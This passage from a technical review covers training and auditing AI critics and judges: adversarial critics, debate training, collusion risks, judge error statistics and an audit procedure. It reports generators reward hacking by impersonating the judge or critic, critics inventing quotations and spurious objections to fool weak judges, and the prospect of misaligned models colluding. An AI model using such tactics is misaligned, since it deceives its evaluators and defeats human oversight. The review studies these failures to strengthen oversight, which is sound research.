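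Compared with CTRL, the full method raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts by 13.5 points but the accuracy of final answers by only 2.5. Recognising an error evidently doesn't mean that the critic can explain it or that the generator can fix it. Stage two alone came within a point of the full method, so combining the two rewards seems to matter more here than training on verdicts first.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic to help a model build web pages. Introducing the critic's rewards in stages worked better than rewarding only accurate verdicts, only helpful advice, or both from the start. *ReCrit* (2026) reports a related result for scientific questions. Rewarding only the final answer had little effect, and the main improvement came from distinguishing advice that repaired an answer from advice that damaged it.

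Writing tasks lack an answer key, and a capable generator may improve a draft whatever the critic says. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues therefore had a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, read the draft, the critique and the revision. The critic's reward was a score from this model that reflected whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice and whether that aspect of the draft improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave more useful advice than gpt-oss-120B did without this training. The content of the advice mattered, since revisions that used the small critic's advice scored 2.78 points higher than the drafts, compared with gains of 0.97 points without advice and 0.55 with advice written for a different draft.

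They then used the revisions to train the generator. Its score on WritingBench rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with a critic trained once, and to 76.7 when critic and generator took turns learning over three rounds. The 0.7-point difference is uncertain because the published margins of error cover repeated outputs from one trained model, not repeated training. In a small blind comparison, human raters also favored alternating training, preferring that model on 36 of 50 prompts and the other on 5. This human check is useful because the critic's reward came entirely from another model. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best candidate as gpt-oss-120B on 89.5% of prompts, but the two judges could still share errors.

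### Critics that try to defeat the generator

An adversarial critic is rewarded when the generator fails, which removes its incentive to be lenient. In *RLAC*, the critic picks one claim in a biography, or one test for a program, that it predicts will fail. An external validator then checks the claim or runs the test. If the critic has found a real error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

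For biographies, the validator was FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia. Training with the adversarial critic raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9% and took 76,800 checks. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 438,949 checks. FactScore supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so these figures would not reveal an error in FactScore that the generator had learned to exploit.

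Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic. The share of correct facts was slightly higher than with the adversarial critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, but partly because the generator wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 errors, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with the adversarial critic. By the later rounds, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, against about 60% for the critic that kept learning. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the original model's 61.9%, so the adversarial critic did not help without a reliable validator.

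The benefit for programming was small. The generator solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark with the adversarial critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems.

Cai and colleagues used expert answers as the reference point. Their critic sees an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question, and has to identify the expert's. The generator is rewarded when the critic picks the wrong one. This teaches the generator to produce answers that look like an expert's, whether or not it learns what makes them good.

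The method worked best on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% from training with an automatic checker and well above the 40.7% from direct imitation of the experts. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% on harder mathematics, compared with 66.2% with a checker and 49.3% for the best alternative without one. On poetry, GPT-5 chose the model's poems over the experts' poems 25.0% of the time, up from 5.9% with direct imitation.

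The critic in this system can also declare a tie, which helps when the generator's answers become as good as the experts' and the critic could otherwise only guess. The best tie rewards in tests on mathematics were 0.55 for the critic and 0.60 for the generator. Their total reward is therefore 1.15 for a tie, compared with 1 when the critic picks a winner. The higher total does not itself encourage the critic to collude, because the critic's updates depend only on its own reward. It gains from a tie only when its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the critic was no longer trained on old answers, which suggests that it may lose the ability to detect earlier tricks as it learns to detect new ones.

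### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate training, a generator and critic argue before a judge, whose verdict determines both rewards. Researchers hope that a critic as capable as the generator can point out flaws that a weaker judge would miss. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges much more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an improvement on reading-comprehension questions where each debater had to defend an assigned answer.

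Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could protect the generator's training itself. The Google DeepMind team used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the correct answers out of the debate training, using them only to measure results. A generator called Alice writes a solution, a critic called Bob argues against it, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is r, the fraction of eight judge votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r, apart from penalties for format and length.

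A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to add comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob as an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

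Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. That share is uncertain because only one run used the correct answers, compared with four debate runs and three without an opponent. The stable accuracy matters more in practice, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

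The runs also differed in how quickly the generator learned. Debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay in reward hacking, and possibly part of the higher peak. Preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than training without an opponent. If they used the same settings, this result would count against that explanation and suggest that the critic has to keep learning.

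Bob's behaviour matched the incentive to exaggerate. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward came only from votes against Alice. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Telling him openly to argue against Alice led to the same behaviour. Some of his objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

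In early experiments without a length limit, the critic, Bob, won on almost all problems by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. The accuracy of the generator, Alice, then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team limited Bob's visible text to between 50 and 150 words, although he could reason privately at greater length. This prevented the collapse but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also point to a concurrent experiment in which the generator's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

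The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Debate still did better than training without an opponent. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy further, nearly to the level of an ordinary debate before the stronger judge.

When the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for classifying her answers correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps a weak judge without training under two conditions. The critic has to classify answers more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead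 of accepting them. A critic with the generator's abilities can meet the first condition, but it can't ensure that the judge checks its claims.

### Whether debaters could collude

Apart from the penalties, Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1, so they can't both gain by cooperating. In the peer-verification game, by contrast, two agents that accepted each other's work could both earn more. The fixed total also limits the danger of using one model for both roles, because if Bob is lenient, he loses exactly what Alice gains.

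One experiment came close to testing collusion. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to convince the judge of the wrong verdict, so Bob had to defend Alice whenever she was wrong. Even with the weakened judge, training overrode the instruction to Alice and raised her accuracy to roughly the same peak as under ordinary instructions, though the judge's verdicts were less reliable. However, an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, and the team did not try models that had already learned to deceive.

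Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Debate training relies on starting with models that don't collude and not rewarding them for learning to. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore suggest training models to debate before using debates to monitor them in deployment.

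## How to check whether a critic is reliable

No critic or training reward guarantees correct verdicts, so an operator has to measure how often the critic is wrong. The usual measure is agreement, the share of verdicts that match an answer key or human labels, but a critic can score well on it and still pass most wrong answers.

### False acceptance and false rejection

When most answers are right, a critic's agreement with the correct labels mainly reflects how it judges right answers. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

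Suppose a critic passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and 90% of the answers are right. Its agreement with the answer key is

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.889

A critic that passed everything would do slightly better, at 90%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

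The first critic passes 93.9% of all answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.939 × 0.9 + 0.061 × 0.1, or 85.1%, and kappa is only about 0.25. A critic that passes everything has a kappa of 0. The choice of statistic also matters for real judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also matched or exceeded the human range on a test based on kappa.

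Kappa still combines false acceptances and false rejections, which have different consequences. In a search system, a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection wastes some queries, so the operator needs to know the rate of each.

With both rates, the operator can also correct the critic's pass rate. If a is the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the critic passes and f the false-acceptance rate, then

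pass rate = f + (t − f)a

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates from a small labelled set and uses this relation to adjust the threshold that a system must meet. The correction fails if the rates change. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge passed about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones before training, and 72% of answers overall. Solving for accuracy gives (72 − 65) / (96 − 65), or 23%, close to the true accuracy of about 20%. After training, the judge passed 94% of answers, and the same calculation with the old rates gives an accuracy of 94%. True accuracy was still about 20%. The estimate was wrong because the judge now passed 91% of wrong answers.

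*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two error rates in its estimate and lets them vary by type of output. This helps when a critic is reliable on short answers and lenient on long ones, but the method still needs labels for each type.

### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

A critic that picks the best of several drafts needs to be tested on how often it picks the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But GPT-5 picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

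Landesberg measures the benefit of selection by recovery:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average quality of the answers chosen by one of three methods: using the judge, picking at random, or always taking the best. As the judge, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every generator, and both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores reflected this. Like the offset in Afrin and Shihab's model, differences between prompts can't help rank answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied.

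Other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B did worst of the judges, although it had written three of the four answers to each prompt in the main dataset. The judges differ in ability, so this comparison does not show how much judging its own answers affected its result. The reference scores also only approximate quality.

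Easy test cases can make a critic look more reliable than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, though GPT-5 had become no better at separating similar answers. A small test on 24 prompts, with several drafts from one generator, was closer to how developers use best-of-n selection. The overall correlation in that test was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%.

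Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, mostly by breaking ties. But direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately in a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the extra computation. Developers therefore need to test the selection procedure their system will use.

### What critic benchmarks measure

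Some public benchmarks test how well a critic chooses among answers to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether a critic can find the one right answer among four, on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. JudgeBench, released in 2024, uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o initially did only slightly better than chance on it.

A general benchmark may not match a developer's needs. Gehrmann points out that a reward model must also reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so two reward models may have no common standard to be judged against. For narrower tasks, a specialised model can beat a general one. Prompted language models judging whether an article supports a summary reached a correlation of at most 0.50 with human judgments, compared with 0.59 for a model trained for the task. The specialised model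 was trained on the same dataset, so part of its lead may come from having learned the annotators' habits.

The same test shows why agreement between critics is a poor substitute for human labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, but no prompted model matched the human labels on more than 74%. The human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Benchmark rank is also an unreliable guide to training results. Liu and colleagues' reasoning and non-reasoning judges did about equally well on fixed answers, but the generators trained with them were very different. In the training tests for *RewardBench 2*, a high score did not ensure good results from reinforcement learning, and reward models tended to work less well when their base model differed from the policy's. This is a reason not to exclude a related critic automatically, but it still needs testing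 because its better training results may come with more shared errors.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can do little to reduce the number of human labels needed when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

They consider a developer who wants to estimate a model's accuracy. The developer has true labels for n answers and only the judge's verdicts for a much larger number, N. A method called prediction-powered inference combines them:

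estimate = average verdict on the N answers + average of (true score − verdict) on the n labelled answers

The second term cancels the judge's average bias. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. If N is very large, the variance of this estimate is

(1 − ρ²) × Var(s) / n

where s is the true score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true scores. Without the judge, the variance is Var(s)/n. Each label is therefore worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with randomly sampled answers and yes-or-no verdicts.

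ρ² is provably at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. No correction can then reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

The saving in labels is often smaller. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 87.5% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge's agreement is also 80%, but ρ² is only about 0.14. Without a judge, the developer needs about 384 labels to estimate the generator's accuracy to within 4 points with 95% confidence. This judge reduces that number to about 330, and the theoretical minimum is 192.

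The developer also needs new labels for each generator, because a judge's bias depends on which model it is scoring. A judge that has the wrong answer to a question marks down a model that answers correctly, so a better model can lose more points. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key substantially changed the ranking of ten leading models. A judge with 85% agreement can have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models whose accuracies differ by more than 30 points.

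A judge can save more labels if it is better than the generator or if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. In tests on MMLU and the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the potential gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. A critic with the generator's own weights is not generally more capable than the generator, so the factor-of-two limit may well apply to it unless the task is easier to check than to do.

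The limit applies to estimates of average accuracy. To measure how often the critic accepts wrong answers, the developer has to know which answers are wrong, and can't learn that from the critic's own verdicts.

### Correcting a judge's biases

Other methods are meant to make the judge itself more accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The best combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a strategy called Combined Budget, reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same strategy at about 15 times the cost.

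Agreement with the reference verdict rose by at most 11.5 percentage points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. Changes for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. Even the best combination disagreed with the reference verdict on 29% of comparisons. A rise in agreement also does not show whether false acceptances fell.

Style biased the judges much more than the order of the answers did. Most judges favoured text with headings and lists over plain prose, with biases of 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias from order was at most 0.04. This matters for training because layout is easy for a generator to learn, as Su's accidental case showed.

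The size of order bias varies by judge and task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second answer. In the same paper, a Llama judge with a fixed budget identified 50% of the top items in a set without any correction and 61% after a correction for bias. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share to only 51% on its own, because the extra information mainly made a wrong ranking more precise. Combined with the bias correction, it raised the share to 82%.

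A judge can also apply a rule differently when it checks many rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long set of rules that included it. Every model tested became less consistent as the set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably help.

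### How judges age

A judge trained on one generation of models may do worse on the next. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same generator. The older generators solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

Judges trained on the older generators' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer generators' answers. Part of this drop may occur because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. Comparing old and retrained judges on the same new answers controls for this difference in difficulty. Retraining raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points for judges that only imitated correct evaluations, and by 4.0 to 7.6 points for those that also learned from incorrect ones through DPO. On the older generators'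 answers, the retrained judges did at most 3.3 points worse than the original judges, and some did better.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to questions that were. An audit that reuses a judge's training questions will therefore tend to overstate the judge's accuracy.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

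A system can also let the critic decide only when it is confident and send the remaining cases to people. Jung and colleagues proposed this for language-model judges. A labelled sample can be used to set the confidence threshold for a required level of agreement, provided that new cases resemble the sample. Dorner and colleagues warn that this approach can bias comparisons between models if the judge abstains more often on one model's answers.

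Using a critic's uncertainty to decide which prompts get better labels depends on the critic being uncertain when it is wrong. Landesberg found that a narrow gap between the top scores was a weak guide to which prompts needed better labels. Confidence intervals and disagreement between repeated runs worked better, but achieved only 26% of the benefit of choosing prompts ideally. For low-stakes uses, choosing prompts at random remained a strong alternative.

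An operator who sends only uncertain or disputed cases to people would miss shared errors in which a critic is confidently wrong and other critics agree with it, as in most of the cases in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. People therefore also need to review a random sample of the accepted answers.

### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a method for auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Developers first check stability by scoring the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the grading criteria are ambiguous. But consistent scores can still be wrong. In Su's case, GPT-4o gave almost the same inflated results in five rounds of grading.

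Google recommends using chance-corrected statistics to compare a critic with human experts, because a lenient critic can score well on raw agreement when most of the test answers are correct. The test set still needs enough wrong answers for the comparison to be informative.

Developers can also use several evaluators and give each one a single criterion, so that good formatting does not influence a score for accuracy. In support of this, Liao and colleagues found that judges were stricter when they checked one rule at a time. Google also suggests running at least two models on each output and using their consensus to spot deterioration without immediate human review, though this could miss a decline that affects all the models. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This addresses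 the shortage of effective votes but can't reveal an error that all the judges make.

Software can automate some of these checks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing judges, released through the research organisation RAND. The number of labels still matters. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for aligning a judge. That may be enough to find obvious faults in a prompt. But if 10% of 40 examples are wrong answers, the judge sees only four, and even if it rejects all four, its false-acceptance rate remains very uncertain.

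If a critic accepts none of n wrong answers, the highest false-acceptance rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | Upper limit on the false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

### An audit of a critic that controls query fan-out

Suppose a search system drafts an answer after each round of queries, and a critic decides whether to accept it or search again. The operator wants to know how often the critic accepts wrong answers, and whether it is more lenient with its own system's generator. An audit could proceed as follows:

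1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble users' questions. Keep them out of all prompts and training data, as in Zhou's hidden-anchor audit.
2. Give the same questions and search results to the system's own generator and to unrelated generators. Keep one answer per question from each.
3. Label every answer with the answer key. If there is no key, have people label the answers without seeing the author or the critic's verdict.
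4. Submit the answers to the critic with the prompt, evidence, history and threshold that the live system uses, and record whether it stops the search.
5. Compare false-acceptance rates by author, on questions that both generators answered wrongly.
6. Repeat the test on answers selected for high critic scores, and again whenever developers retrain either model.

The operator has to label both accepted and rejected answers. Labelling only the accepted ones gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the generator's accuracy as well as the critic's. Using the critic to find the wrong answers would be worse, because it would miss the errors the critic accepts.

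Comparing answers to the same questions helps to control for difficulty, as the evaluator-quality baseline does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-acceptance rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196

wrong answers. The formula treats the groups as independent, and using the same questions may reduce the number somewhat.

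To find 200 questions that both generators get wrong, the operator has to test many more. If each generator is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail on 9% of questions, so the operator needs about 2,200. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both fail on 17.4%, and about 1,150 questions are enough. An answer key makes an audit of this size practical. Without one, the audit could require thousands of human judgments.

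Suppose the critic accepts 40 of 200 wrong answers (20%) from its own system's generator and 20 of 200 (10%) from an unrelated one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 percentage points. The critic is more lenient with its own generator's errors, but those errors might be more convincing to any reader.

To check this, the operator can give the same answers to an unrelated critic of similar ability. If it accepts 15% and 12%, the first critic's extra leniency is

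(20 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 7 points

With 200 answers per group, the interval for this figure runs from about −3 to 17 points if the four rates are independent, so the audit has not shown that relatedness matters. With 400 answers per group and the same rates, the interval would just exclude zero. An operator who only wants to know whether the critic is safe to use needs only the first comparison.

The test on selected answers checks for reward hacking. For each question, the generator writes 16 drafts, the critic scores them all, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. If the critic accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 60% of wrong answers selected this way, choosing the highest-scoring draft is already exposing the critic's weaknesses. Retraining can expose more, so the operator should repeat both tests with fresh questions after every update. If each audit has a 5% chance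 of a false alarm, ten independent audits have a 40% chance of at least one, so the operator should confirm an unexpected result on a second sample before replacing the critic.

To check whether the critic stops the search too early, the operator can override it on a random sample of accepted answers and let the system search for another round. The change in accuracy measures the effect of stopping when the critic did. The operator should also count the right answers that the critic rejects and the extra queries that follow, since a critic that rejects everything would pass the false-acceptance test.

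### What the audit would miss

A test on fixed answers, such as a sample of 200 wrong ones, will probably miss a very rare weakness. With longer training, a generator could exploit a weakness that even the test on selected drafts missed. Even a critic proven to accept fewer than 5% of wrong answers still accepts some, and a generator can learn to produce them.

The labels can also share the critic's errors. If a well-written but false web page misleads both the critic and the human labellers, the audit will count a false acceptance as a correct one. Checking a sample against a second, independent reference reduces this risk, although both references could rely on the same false source.

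Questions with known answers also differ from much of what users ask, which may have no answer or depend on pages that changed that morning. Zhang and Sun deleted the key evidence to make unanswerable versions of their questions. This tests whether a critic can detect missing evidence, but not whether it can detect false information on a newly changed page.

An audit with fresh copies of the models can't reveal behaviour that develops through repeated contact. Comparing verdicts with and without the author's name, past messages or shared history can help detect this behaviour, but only if the test includes enough history. In the peer-verification game, for example, a test that ended after the first episode would have found no mutual acceptance without the log.
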